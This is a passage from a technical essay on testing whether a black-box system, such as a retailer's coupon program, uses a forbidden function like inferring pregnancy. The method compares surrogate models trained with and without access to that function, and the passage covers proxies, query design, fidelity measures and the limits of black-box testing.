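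The surrogate that has only engagement is an ideal case because engagement is independent of pregnancy, so no computation on it could reveal who is pregnant. Most lists of permitted information are much longer, and deleting the obvious columns is not enough to stop a surrogate from inferring pregnancy from the rest.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, demonstrated this with data on 1,994 American communities. They removed the columns that measured race directly and trained a linear formula (a weighted sum of its inputs) to predict violent crime from the remaining 90. The input most closely associated with the communities' racial composition had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, while a combination of 58 inputs, weighted much as the formula weighted them, reached 0.85. An auditor who deleted only the most closely associated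 input would leave most of that combination in place.

Adler and colleagues developed a procedure that keeps the columns but changes their values so that they no longer reveal the attribute. Suppose the attribute is pregnancy and a column records how many bottles of lotion each customer bought. The procedure ranks pregnant and non-pregnant customers separately by the number of bottles, then gives the customers at each rank the value midway between the two groups' values. If three pregnant customers bought 2, 4 and 6 bottles and three others bought 0, 2 and 4, both groups end up with 1, 3 and 5. The column no longer separates the groups, but it still shows who bought more lotion than others in her own group. This method makes the two groups equal with the smallest possible total change to the values. The procedure does this for every numerical column. In columns of categories, it moves people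 between categories until both groups have the same share in each.

The data count as *obscured* if no function can predict the removed attribute from them with a balanced error rate below a chosen level. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates in each group, so blind guessing between two groups scores 50% whatever their sizes. Adler and colleagues audit a model by running it on the obscured data without retraining it, and they take the drop in accuracy as the attribute's influence.

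The method was tested on decision trees, support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary) and neural networks, using five data sets. One data set was artificial, with 6,000 items and columns containing the row number $i$, its double $2i$, its negative $-i$, a random number and a constant. Obscuring any one of the first three attributes reduced accuracy from 100% to about 50%. This happened even with a decision tree that used only the column $i$, because the other two columns predict $i$ perfectly. An older method that shuffles columns showed no effect from $2i$ or $-i$ on that tree.

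The results on real data were less clear. In census records of 48,842 people, education appears once as a name and once as a number. When either was obscured, a decision tree gave the same output as before for 65% of people, compared with 92% when race was obscured. For 38,624 released prisoners, all three kinds of model depended most on prior arrests, age at release and time served. For 3,955 chemistry experiments, the analysis identified electronegativity, which chemists already considered important. For 1,000 German credit applicants, the ranking of attributes was mostly noise until Adler and colleagues replaced accuracy with a kind of fidelity, the agreement between the model's outputs before and after obscuring.

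In a surrogate test, the auditor would instead pair the obscured records with the target system's outputs on the *original* records, then train the surrogate that lacks the function on these pairs. In a related check on the artificial data, Adler and colleagues retrained a model on the obscured records and got scores very similar to those from the audit.

In the four-product example, obscuring the purchases spreads each group evenly over all four products. A surrogate given engagement and obscured purchases matches the masked program on 50% of customers, and adding pregnancy status raises this to 100%. It matches the harmless program on 75% of customers with or without the status, if the procedure evenly distributes the customers it moves. The gaps are therefore the same as before, but the surrogate can still make some innocent use of purchases.

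Datta and colleagues point out that obscuring assumes the chosen algorithms can learn how the proxies relate to the other attributes. Adler and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the removal of all influence, because they treat one column at a time. In the coin-toss example from the impossibility proof, the coin $C$ and the quantity $M = C \oplus Z$ are each independent of pregnancy, so each column already has the same distribution in both groups and the procedure leaves it unchanged. A surrogate that has both columns can compute $C \oplus M = Z$ and recover pregnancy exactly.

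### Limiting the computation

A surrogate can have all the information that the forbidden function needs and still be unable to perform it, if its design allows too little computation. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the general point with an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, though a simple classifier can use only the plain text. How much information is *usable* therefore depends on which predictors are allowed. The application to forbidden functions is based on reasoning, and no experiments support it yet.

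A decision tree chooses its output by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the record, which has one entry for each of the four products and one for engagement. If the auditor limits how many tests the tree may apply to any one customer, the best possible trees match the two programs as follows.

| Most tests per customer | Masked, without status | Masked, with status | Harmless, without status | Harmless, with status |
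|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap appears only when each tree has two tests. With one test, neither tree can combine engagement with anything else. With three, the tree without the status can test for high engagement, then $a_1$, then $a_2$, and the last two tests together amount to inferring pregnancy.

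An auditor who tried surrogates of only one size could easily miss the gap. Researchers who train classifiers on activations disagree about a similar choice, with some recommending simple classifiers, others complex ones, and others a range of sizes. For an audit, it seems best to try a range of sizes and report the gap at each.

A surrogate can also regain the function because of how the data are stored. If the product is stored in a single field and the tree is allowed to split that field's values into any two sets, one test can separate $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the rest. The tree without the status then needs only two tests to copy the masked program perfectly, so the gap disappears.

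The surrogate with the function must be able to use what it receives, and a limit can also take away that ability. Suppose both surrogates are formulas that add up a weight for each entry and send the advertisement when the total is high enough. Such a formula can identify pregnant customers perfectly by giving weight to $a_1$ and $a_2$, but it cannot make high engagement count in favour of the advertisement for some customers and against it for others. It matches the masked program on at most 75% of customers whether or not it receives the status, so the gap is zero even though the program breaks the rule.

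For a rule against planning, the auditor can limit three obvious things: explicit search (a routine that tries out moves and compares where they lead), repetition (running the same steps again to improve an answer), and depth (the number of layers in a network). Removing the search routine alone is a weak restriction. Research on chess networks that choose a move in a single pass suggests that a network with many layers can perform several steps of computation within that pass. A surrogate that reads its own earlier output before producing the next regains the repetition that the auditor removed.

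A large surrogate might also replace computation with memory, storing good moves for thousands of positions and reproducing the results of a search without searching. It would then do well on those positions whether or not the target system plans, and only unfamiliar positions could reveal a gap between the two systems.

### Keeping the function out of the training data

A surrogate with plenty of information and computing power might still lack the function if it never had the chance to learn it. This is difficult to arrange because the surrogate can learn the function from the target system's own outputs. Each pregnant customer in the training data is an example of how the retailer treats pregnant customers. The auditor would have to leave out some of these examples, and no experiment has yet shown how well this works in a surrogate test.

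Leaving all pregnant customers out of the training data goes too far, because pregnancy status would then have the same value in every record and the surrogate that receives it could not learn what difference it makes. In the masked example, both surrogates would learn to send the advertisement to customers with low engagement. They would match the program on every customer who isn't pregnant and on none who is, so both would score 50% and the gap would be zero.

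A real store sells dozens of products associated with pregnancy, so the auditor could leave the buyers of some of these products out of the training data and test both surrogates on them. The surrogate that is given each customer's pregnancy status could learn from the remaining pregnant customers how the system treats pregnancy and apply this to the buyers left out. The other surrogate would have no training examples of the products that were left out. If the first surrogate matched the system more closely on these buyers, this would suggest that the system treats the products alike because they all indicate pregnancy.

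The surrogate could still be able to perform the function for two reasons. The customers left out may also buy products that remain in the training data, which would give the surrogate another way to make the same inference. The surrogate may also have learned the function before the audit began. A language model trained on ordinary text has very probably been exposed to the connection between prenatal vitamins and pregnancy, and removing shop records does not undo that. A surrogate trained from scratch is therefore safer than a pretrained one, though it will usually need more queries to reach the same fidelity.

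### The regress

Each of these methods can fail without visible signs, so the auditor needs evidence that the surrogate lacks the function. But deciding whether a model contains a forbidden function is the problem the surrogate was supposed to solve. Testing the surrogate with another pair of surrogates would raise the same doubt about that pair.

The regress can stop because the auditor built the surrogate and has internal access to it. They can use any method on the surrogate that a retailer can refuse to allow on its own system. They can also keep the surrogate small, which nobody outside the company can do with the target.

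When the auditor has withheld information from the surrogate, they can check the data instead of the model. By the independence property of Datta and colleagues, it is enough that the surrogate's inputs, taken together, are independent of pregnancy. If engagement is the only input, the auditor can check this with four counts (pregnant or not, high or low engagement), apart from sampling error.

With ninety inputs, there are too many combinations to count. The auditor can train predictors of pregnancy on the surrogate's inputs, but even if they all fail, another predictor might succeed. Adler and colleagues' definition of obscured data requires that *every* function fail, which no finite series of trials can establish for a rich set of inputs.

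Surrogates with limited computation can sometimes be checked in a different way, by listing all of them. In the example, a computer can list every tree that applies at most two tests to the five entries and confirm that none of them separates the masked program's customers correctly. No such list is possible for a large neural network, so the auditor has to argue from the design.

It is harder to choose a surrogate that cannot plan than one that cannot infer pregnancy. In chess, the position and the rules determine the result of any search through future moves, so a surrogate that receives the full position always has the information it needs to plan. Withholding information would mean hiding part of the board, which would damage the surrogate's play for reasons unrelated to planning. The remaining options are to restrict the surrogate's computation or its training data, but it is harder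 to prove that these restrictions prevent planning.

If the surrogate meant to lack the function can partly perform it, the gap between the two surrogates shrinks. This flaw can cause the test to miss a system that contains the forbidden function, but it doesn't cause the test to flag a system that lacks it. An auditor who finds a large gap therefore has less reason to worry about the regress, in which the surrogate must itself be tested for the function, than one who finds no gap.

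### Readable surrogates and restricted ones

The regress would be less of a problem if the auditor could read the surrogate. Yeom and colleagues did something close to this with the Strategic Subject List, a score that the Chicago Police Department used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. They had no direct access to the model, so they fitted a linear formula to its eight input variables and its scores for 290,085 people. The formula explained about 80% of the variance in the scores.

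They then searched the formula for proxies. A piece of the formula could include any fraction of each weighted term, from none to all of it. They measured a piece's association with race as the squared correlation between the two, and its influence as its variance divided by the variance of the whole formula. Among pieces with an association of at least 0.03, the greatest influence was about 0.11. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, it was below 0.01. Yeom and colleagues concluded that the formula contained only weak proxies. They also proved that for linear formulas, the exact version of their search, when it runs to completion, finds a proxy if and only if one exists.

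This settles whether the surrogate contains a linear proxy, but it settles much less about the police score, because the formula leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. Whatever the police score does in that fifth, including any nonlinear use of race, is missing from the surrogate, much as the suspect coupons were missing from the surrogate with 94% fidelity.

Models also quickly become hard to read as they grow. Adler and colleagues trained decision trees to copy their support vector machines and other trees, but on the real data the copies were too large for a person to compare with the audit's results, so they had to compute a score for each attribute from the trees. Even a linear formula can mislead a reader. In the community crime data, Yeom and colleagues found a part of the model whose variance was 14.5 times that of the whole, because other terms cancelled most of it. Someone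 reading the 90 weights would be unlikely to notice this.

A surrogate restricted by design can otherwise be as large and flexible as the auditor likes. It can therefore copy the target system's innocent behaviour more closely, which leaves less unexplained behaviour that could come from a forbidden function. But the auditor has to trust that the restriction works, and when it relies on obscuring or on a depth limit, the arguments for it have known gaps.

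The restricted surrogate is the better choice when the permitted inputs are few and independent of the protected attribute, because the auditor can confirm from the data that the surrogate has nothing to infer the attribute from. When there are many inputs, a readable surrogate is a useful check on the restriction. If a linear formula or a small tree can predict pregnancy from the supposedly safe inputs, a flexible surrogate probably can too, and the auditor should repair the restriction before querying the retailer's system.

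## Querying the system and measuring how well the surrogate copies it

After designing the two surrogates, the auditor needs outputs from the retailer's system to train them on and a way to measure how well they copy it. Poor choices here can hide a forbidden function that the surrogates would otherwise reveal.

### The whole system or one component

Suppose one component of the retailer's system gives each customer a score from 0 to 1, and another puts the diaper coupon in the booklet if the score is above 0.8. An auditor who can query only the whole system sees only whether the booklet contains the coupon. If pregnancy raises a customer's score from 0.3 to 0.6, the booklet stays the same. A surrogate trained on the scores could detect this change, but one trained on the booklets could not.

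To query the scoring component alone, the auditor needs access to its inputs and outputs and a log of the inputs it receives in normal use. The retailer can provide both without showing any code. The auditor needs the log because the component may receive only a few summary numbers that an earlier part of the system computes from each customer record. An auditor who made up such numbers might test combinations that never occur. If one of the numbers already indicates pregnancy, the earlier part made the inference and the scoring component only uses it, so the auditor has to test the earlier part too.

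When only the whole system can be queried, a fidelity gap suggests that something between the record and the booklet depends on pregnancy, but it doesn't show which component. The lack of a gap is weak evidence about any one component, because a later component may discard what an earlier one inferred.

### Which records to submit

Much of what we know about copying a model through queries comes from security researchers who study it as a form of theft. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes thieves who want a working product, and so need accuracy, from those who want to study the original's weaknesses, and so need fidelity. An auditor also needs fidelity.

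Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that the copy and the original agree on an input drawn from a given distribution. The same copy can therefore have very different fidelities for different distributions. In one experiment, they repeatedly copied a network that sorts small pictures of clothing, using the network's own training pictures. Fidelity was 93.4% on new pictures of clothing, 67.1% on pictures altered to make the original misclassify them, and 60.2% on random pixels. Giving the copy the same starting weights and the same order of training examples as the original raised fidelity on new pictures of clothing only to 93.7%, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

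For the retailer, randomly filled shopping baskets would be the counterpart of random pixels. Real customer records are a better starting point, and experiments by Stanton and colleagues support this. They trained one network to copy the pooled predictions of five others. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs to the training images made the copy worse. Blending pairs of real images gave the best agreement, 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping.

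Whether the target system has seen the records before also affects how well the surrogate copies it. Stanton and colleagues split photographs in half and trained the teachers on one half. Students trained on the other half matched the teachers more closely than students trained on the teachers' half. Students trained on both halves did best, but reached only about 85% agreement. An auditor should therefore ask for some records that the retailer did not use to build its system, such as those of recent customers.

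### Labels or scores

A system may return only its chosen label, the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely labels, or the scores of all labels. Scores are more informative than a label alone because they show how close a decision was. An auditor who sees only that a customer got no coupon cannot tell whether the system put the probability of a coupon at 0.49 or 0.01.

Training can also give more weight to the smaller scores. A common method is to divide the raw scores by a number $\tau$, called the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With $\tau = 4$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for three coupons become 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, so how the system ranks the two unlikely coupons has more influence on the surrogate's training.

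The auditor may not need every score. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 1,000 categories by querying it on about 130,000 images. One of their copies reached a fidelity of 84.2% when it learned from all 1,000 probabilities and 84.5% when it learned from only the top five, on a lenient measure that considers five labels per image. Reducing the output to a single label does more harm to the copy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reports that students gained less from their teachers when they saw only the top label, particularly with little training data. That experiment measured accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

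The surrogate should learn only from the system's outputs, even if the auditor also knows the correct answers, such as which customers used their coupons. When Stanton and colleagues mixed correct answers into the training of their students, agreement with the teacher did not consistently improve. When the teacher was a group of networks, a large share of correct answers reduced agreement.

### How many queries

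Jagielski and colleagues measured how fidelity rises with the number of queries on two sets of small colour images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They compared ordinary training on the queried images with MixMatch, which also trains the copy on its own guesses about images the thief has not submitted.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, MixMatch |
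|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 97.6% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries gave better copies than 4,000 queries did without it. This would help an auditor who has plenty of customer records but is allowed only a few hundred queries by the retailer. But MixMatch trains the surrogate on its own guesses. If the surrogate has not yet seen the effect of the forbidden function, it will guess outputs that lack it, and training on those guesses will reinforce the error. Average fidelity would then rise even though the surrogate had not copied the suspect behaviour.

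More queries do not always produce a near-perfect copy. Stanton and colleagues came close to one with digit-reading networks, where the students had up to about 700,000 extra images to learn from, although the teacher had trained on only 200. With photograph-sorting networks, agreement on new photographs stayed below 80% even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. A larger student did not help much either, as doubling its depth added only two or three points in a related test with groups of networks as teachers. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the training procedure.

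An auditor can check whether more queries would help by training the surrogates on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If fidelity is still rising at the end, the surrogates need more data. If it has levelled off well below 100%, more data of the same kind will probably not help.

### Which records to hold back

The auditor has to measure fidelity on records that were not used to train the surrogates. The usual practice is to set aside a random sample, but this tests only whether a surrogate copies the system on the kinds of customer found in the training data.

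In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed how much such a test can miss. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and scored them on choosing the right closing bracket. They then simplified one attention head by reducing the vectors that determine which positions it attends to from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the original and simplified models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made a different prediction.

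Another simplification, which forced the head to attend to a single earlier bracket, remained faithful to the original on new patterns. It was unfaithful only on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original, among characters the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on three other programming languages. When the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier in the program, simplifying one head in particular reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which copies earlier text. Agreement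 did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java programs.

Friedman and colleagues made these simplified models by changing the inside of the original instead of training a new model on its outputs, so the models were not surrogates in the sense of this test. The experiment also needed internal access, which allowed them to check both what the simplified head attended to and what the model predicted. A surrogate trained from scratch has even less in common with the target system, so it seems at least as likely to diverge from it on unfamiliar inputs.

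More recent work on distillation gives similar warnings. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's good score should not count by itself as evidence of a faithful copy, and cites cases where ordinary scores missed privacy leaks in distilled language models and changes in the behaviour of distilled code models. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that compressing a model can change its social biases without standard measures showing it. Both points matter to an auditor because a forbidden function is often the kind of property that an average score doesn't show.

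The auditor of the retailer should therefore hold back a random sample and also some whole groups, such as every customer in one region or everyone who bought a certain brand of vitamins. The auditor should choose these groups before training, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

### Measuring fidelity

For labels, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that match. It needs a baseline because if the system sends the diaper coupon to 10% of customers, a surrogate that never sends it agrees with the system 90% of the time.

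Two models can also agree because both are right. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network on the correct labels of about 1.3 million images, without using the original's outputs. Its fidelity to the original was 95.1% on the five-label measure. A network of the same design trained to copy the original reached 96.2%, so copying added only about one percentage point.

As a control, Stanton and colleagues therefore trained another student in the same way to copy a different teacher, then measured its agreement with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as well as the student trained on the first teacher's outputs. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles from collisions, compared each student with an identical one trained without a teacher. Copying brought the student's probabilities closer to the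 teacher's in all 30 pairs of teacher and student, and reduced the distance by more than half on average.

That distance was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares whole sets of probabilities. If the system gives output $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the surrogate gives it $q(y)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the system and the surrogate give identical probabilities. If the system gives the coupon a probability of 0.6 and the surrogate gives it 0.9, both send it and count as agreeing, but the divergence is 0.45 bits.

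When the output is a number, such as a risk score, the auditor can use the mean absolute difference or $R^2$:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|S(x_i)-T(x_i)|, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (T(x_i)-S(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (T(x_i)-\bar T)^2},$$

where $\bar T$ is the system's average output. The mean absolute difference is in the same units as the score, so it is easy to interpret. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that gives everyone the average score.

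The two measures treat rare, large errors differently. Suppose the system's scores have a variance of 100. One surrogate scores every customer 0.3 points too high, and another matches the system exactly for 99% of customers but scores the other 1% 30 points too low. Both have a mean absolute difference of 0.3, but their $R^2$ values are 0.999 and 0.91 respectively, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The second surrogate is far more relevant to an auditor looking for a function that affects few customers, so it makes sense to report both measures and examine the largest errors individually.

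$R^2$ also depends on how much the scores vary among the customers tested. A surrogate with an average squared error of 4 has an $R^2$ of 0.96 in a group whose scores have a variance of 100, but only 0.75 in a group whose scores have a variance of 16, even though its average error is the same in both.

### Randomness in the target system

Some systems give different answers to the same question, and this limits how well any surrogate can match them. If the retailer's system sends a certain customer the coupon on 80% of occasions, the best a surrogate with a fixed answer can do is always to predict the coupon, which is right 80% of the time. Over $N$ records, the highest agreement rate that such a surrogate can expect is

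$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_y \Pr\big(T(x_i)=y\big).$$

The auditor can estimate this ceiling by submitting some records many times and noting how often each one's most common answer appears. Submitting each record only twice and counting matches underestimates it. For the customer above, two answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, but the ceiling is 0.80.

When a system acts partly at random, the agreement rate can also miss a forbidden function entirely. Suppose the system sends the baby advertisement at random to 30% of pregnant customers and 5% of others. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no advertisement" for everyone, so surrogates with and without access to pregnancy status agree with the system equally often. The fidelity gap is zero, even though pregnancy makes the advertisement six times as likely. To detect this effect, the auditor has to let the surrogates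 output probabilities and compare those with how often the system sends the advertisement.

For numerical outputs, Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, calculated the exact effect of randomness when the target is a linear formula plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the student is also a linear formula. The expected squared difference between the student and the noise-free target is proportional to $\sigma^2$, and on the training records it equals $\sigma^2 d/n$ for $d$ inputs and $n$ records. The expected error against the truth also includes the target's own mistakes and noise in the truth, so even a perfect copy of a bad system has a large error by this measure.

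Averaging $k$ answers to the same record divides the noise variance by $k$. In the linear case, ten answers to each of 1,000 records therefore reduce the error as much as one answer to each of 10,000 similar records. The 10,000 records cover more kinds of customer, so an auditor with a fixed number of queries should usually use them on new records for training and save repeated queries for the test set. Averaging the test answers raises the highest $R^2$ a surrogate can be expected to reach. If the scores have a variance of 100, of which 10 is noise, that limit is 0.90 on single answers and about 0.99 on averages of ten.

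Language models need more care to copy. Cui and Pei trained ten small "student" models to copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on biomedical questions. Students that learned from a single sampled answer to each question gave a narrower range of answers than GPT-2. In another experiment, slightly changing a student's starting weights noticeably changed how well it matched the model it was copying. They recommend averaging over several starting points for large students, and an auditor should likewise train each surrogate more than once.

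### Rare inputs

Suppose the retailer's system uses pregnancy status only for customers with an unusual pattern of purchases that appears in 1 record out of 10,000. A surrogate that lacks this function but copies everything else perfectly agrees with the system on 99.99% of records, so the fidelity gap cannot be larger than 0.01 percentage points. Agreement can vary far more than that between training runs, which would hide a gap this small.

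The auditor may not even come across the behaviour. If a fraction $p$ of records triggers it, the chance that $n$ random queries include at least one such record is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95%,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

which is about 30,000 queries when $p = 1/10{,}000$. One example is also too few for training. A surrogate that receives pregnancy status still has to learn what the system does with it, and if it never learns this, it fails on the same records as the other surrogate and the gap disappears. If it needs 20 examples, the auditor must submit about 280,000 random records to have a 95% chance of getting them, and still more to have some left for testing.

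A forbidden function can be active on a very small fraction of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer of $3k$ units can produce a nonzero output on only $1/m^k$ of all possible inputs, where $m$ is the number of values each input can take. For image pixels with 256 possible values and $k = 3$, nine hidden units can confine the behaviour to about one input in 17 million. In the worst case, copying such a network exactly takes on the order of $m^k$ queries, even if every query returns the raw scores.

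### Targeted and adaptive queries

Targeted queries help when the auditor has some idea where the behaviour might occur. Suppose the auditor suspects that it affects only buyers of prenatal vitamins, who make up 1% of customers. If this is correct, the behaviour occurs in 1 in 100 of their records, and about 300 random queries within the group give a 95% chance of finding it. The largest possible fidelity gap in the group is one percentage point. The auditor should report the group's result separately, or weight the group at 1% when calculating fidelity for the whole store. The 300 queries do not test the other 99% of customers, where the behaviour may occur if the suspicion is wrong.

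With access to a component, the auditor can also submit inputs that the rest of the system rarely passes to it. The auditor can then study a score at every level, even if it affects the booklet only above 0.8.

*Adaptive* querying uses the answers received so far to choose the next query. Engineers do this when the system they are testing is slow. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) mentions a satellite simulation that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day, which is too slow for running thousands of tests. Engineers therefore train fast surrogates and use them to look for situations where the real system might fail. Four of the 14 papers classified there used several surrogates together. Engineers accept the surrogates' prediction when the surrogates agree closely. Otherwise, they run the real system and can use the result to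 improve the surrogates.

An auditor could apply the same idea to the surrogates with and without the function. Pregnancy status seems to matter for the records on which the two give different answers, so the system's answers to those records are the most informative. No one has tried this in a surrogate test. It should work best when the behaviour has already appeared a few times and the auditor wants more examples. If the behaviour is missing from both surrogates' training data, they will probably give the same answers on the records that would trigger it, and adaptive querying will not select those records.

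For some small networks, adaptive queries can do much better than training. Jagielski and colleagues developed a method for networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output zero until their input becomes positive and then rise in a straight line. As the input to the network moves along a straight line, the network's raw scores follow straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The method locates these bends and compares the slopes on each side to recover the network's weights without training a copy. It requires raw scores at very high numerical precision, which a retailer is unlikely to provide, and it applies only to this simple design.

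Targeted and adaptive queries heavily overrepresent unusual customers. The resulting records are useful for training the surrogate, but fidelity measured on them does not show how well it copies the system across the store's customers as a whole. The auditor should therefore draw the random test sample before any adaptive querying begins and keep it out of the search.

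## Deciding from the results whether the function is present

Measuring both surrogates can give the auditor four possible results. In the table, a surrogate "matches" if its fidelity on fresh records is close to the maximum that the target system's randomness allows.

| Result | What it supports | Other explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both surrogates match | The tested behaviour does not require the function | The surrogate without the function can perform it after all; the records never triggered it; the system performs it with no effect on the outputs | Try to predict pregnancy from that surrogate's inputs; submit unusual records; run a positive control |
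| Only the surrogate with the function matches | The outputs depend on the function's result or on something correlated with it | A correlated quantity, such as age; an innocent rule that the other surrogate was too weak to learn; an input that already supplies pregnancy status | Give both surrogates the correlated quantity; use more records and larger surrogates; inspect the inputs |
| Neither matches | Nothing yet | Both surrogates are too weak; the permitted information omits something innocent that the system uses | Use larger surrogates and more records; review the list of permitted information |
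| Only the surrogate without the function matches | An error in the test | A failed training run; false patterns learned from the extra input; chance | Retrain both surrogates several times; check the pregnancy data |

The retailer's program may still infer pregnancy even when both surrogates match its outputs, so a match does not clear the retailer. Similarly, a printed table of products up to 10 × 10 gives the same answers as a pocket calculator on those questions, although only the calculator multiplies. Larger numbers would reveal the difference, and the next check includes unusual records for the same reason.

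A surrogate can also fail for reasons other than lacking the function. A table with only half the entries would fail to copy the calculator because the table is too small, which does not show that the task requires multiplication. One successful surrogate proves that the behaviour does not require the function, but to prove that it does, the auditor would have to rule out every possible surrogate without the function, including those nobody has tried. A fidelity gap therefore shows only that the tested surrogates could not fully reproduce the behaviour without the function.

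If the gap might come from age, the auditor can give age to both surrogates and see whether the gap disappears. The added quantity must not let a surrogate infer pregnancy, because then a real gap would disappear too.

Sometimes neither surrogate matches the system but one is clearly better, with fidelities of, say, 70% and 75%. This still suggests that the outputs depend on pregnancy, but it is weaker evidence than the same gap between 94% and 99%. The better surrogate fails to reproduce a quarter of the outputs, and an innocent rule that affects those outputs might explain the gap.

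### What tests can refute and verify

In software testing, too, a success and a failure can prove different things. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) worked out which requirements a tester can refute or verify by observing only a system's behaviour. In their simplest model, a system is a set of input-output pairs, and one input may have several outputs.

A *prohibition* is a requirement that a system cannot break by losing behaviours, such as "never send the diaper coupon to a child". An *obligation* is a requirement that a system cannot break by gaining behaviours, such as "be able to send the coupon in Spanish". Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that tests can refute only prohibitions and verify only obligations, apart from trivial requirements that every system meets or none does. One coupon sent to a child refutes the prohibition, but a million records without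 such a coupon do not verify it. A single coupon sent in Spanish verifies the obligation, which no number of coupons sent in English can refute.

This holds even for an infinite number of tests. A system may act partly at random, so the tester can never rule out that a record would get a different output next time. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Torabi Dashti and Basin replace "bugs" with "behaviours", because a bug can also be a missing behaviour.

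Testers often assume that the same input always produces the same output. Because of this assumption, a tester calls a coffee machine faulty if it takes a coin and returns no coffee. A slot machine has to be able to pay out, but its output varies for the same input, so no losing streak proves that it can't pay out. Tests cannot verify the assumption, because it is itself a prohibition on a second output for the same input. An auditor has to confirm it from the code or report it as an assumption.

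The retailer's rule is neither a prohibition nor an obligation. Put strictly, it might require that any advertisement a pregnant customer could receive could also go to other customers with the same permitted information. A system that may send anything to anyone obeys this rule. It would break the rule if it stopped sending baby advertisements to customers who are not pregnant, and obey it again if it resumed, so both losing and gaining behaviours can affect whether a system complies.

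Torabi Dashti and Basin discuss a similar privacy requirement: every output must be possible for at least two inputs, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. No test can refute this requirement by showing that a system violates it, because the tester can never rule out that the system may return any output for any input, and such a system would meet the requirement. The same reasoning applies to the strict rule about pregnancy. A surrogate test therefore provides statistical evidence about the rule but cannot refute or verify it in this sense. Torabi Dashti and Basin do not cover probabilistic guarantees in their theory.

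Their simplest model cannot even express a structural rule, which forbids the retailer from computing pregnancy status at all. The model treats two programs with the same input-output pairs as one system, so it cannot count one as obeying the rule and the other as breaking it.

### Whether a copy shares the original's properties

An auditor can sometimes infer from a harmless surrogate that the target system is harmless too, depending on the property being tested and how exact the copy is. Angius and Primiero, in *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts*, distinguish three kinds of software copy. An exact copy has all the original's behaviours and no others, an inexact copy has all of them and some more, and an approximate copy has only some of them.

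Only exact copies are certain to preserve a system's *safety* and *liveness* properties. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties require that something good keeps happening. For example, a microwave oven is safe in this sense if it never emits microwaves with the door open.

A property of the original can sometimes also be inferred from its copy. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, report that if an inexact copy satisfies a safety property, so does the original. This is because such a copy does everything the original does, so if the copy never does the unsafe thing, neither does the original. A trained surrogate is seldom such a copy, because it usually misses some of the target's outputs and adds others.

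Ceragioli and Primiero define looser standards for machine-learning systems. They use "copy" to mean a system that shares either its learning algorithm or its training data with the original, but not both, rather than a model trained on the original's outputs. But their standards compare only output probabilities, so an auditor could apply them to surrogates. The strictest standard requires the same probability for every output. A looser one requires this only for the outputs that matter, and two others let the copy give those outputs a higher probability than the original does. In one of their examples, a program slightly overestimates the chance of serious hepatitis, which may be acceptable if doctors use the program to decide who needs further tests.

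Such a one-sided copy could give an auditor an upper limit on the system's probabilities. If the surrogate's probability for the diaper coupon is always at least as high as the system's, and it stays below 5% for some group of customers, the system's probability for that group is also below 5%.

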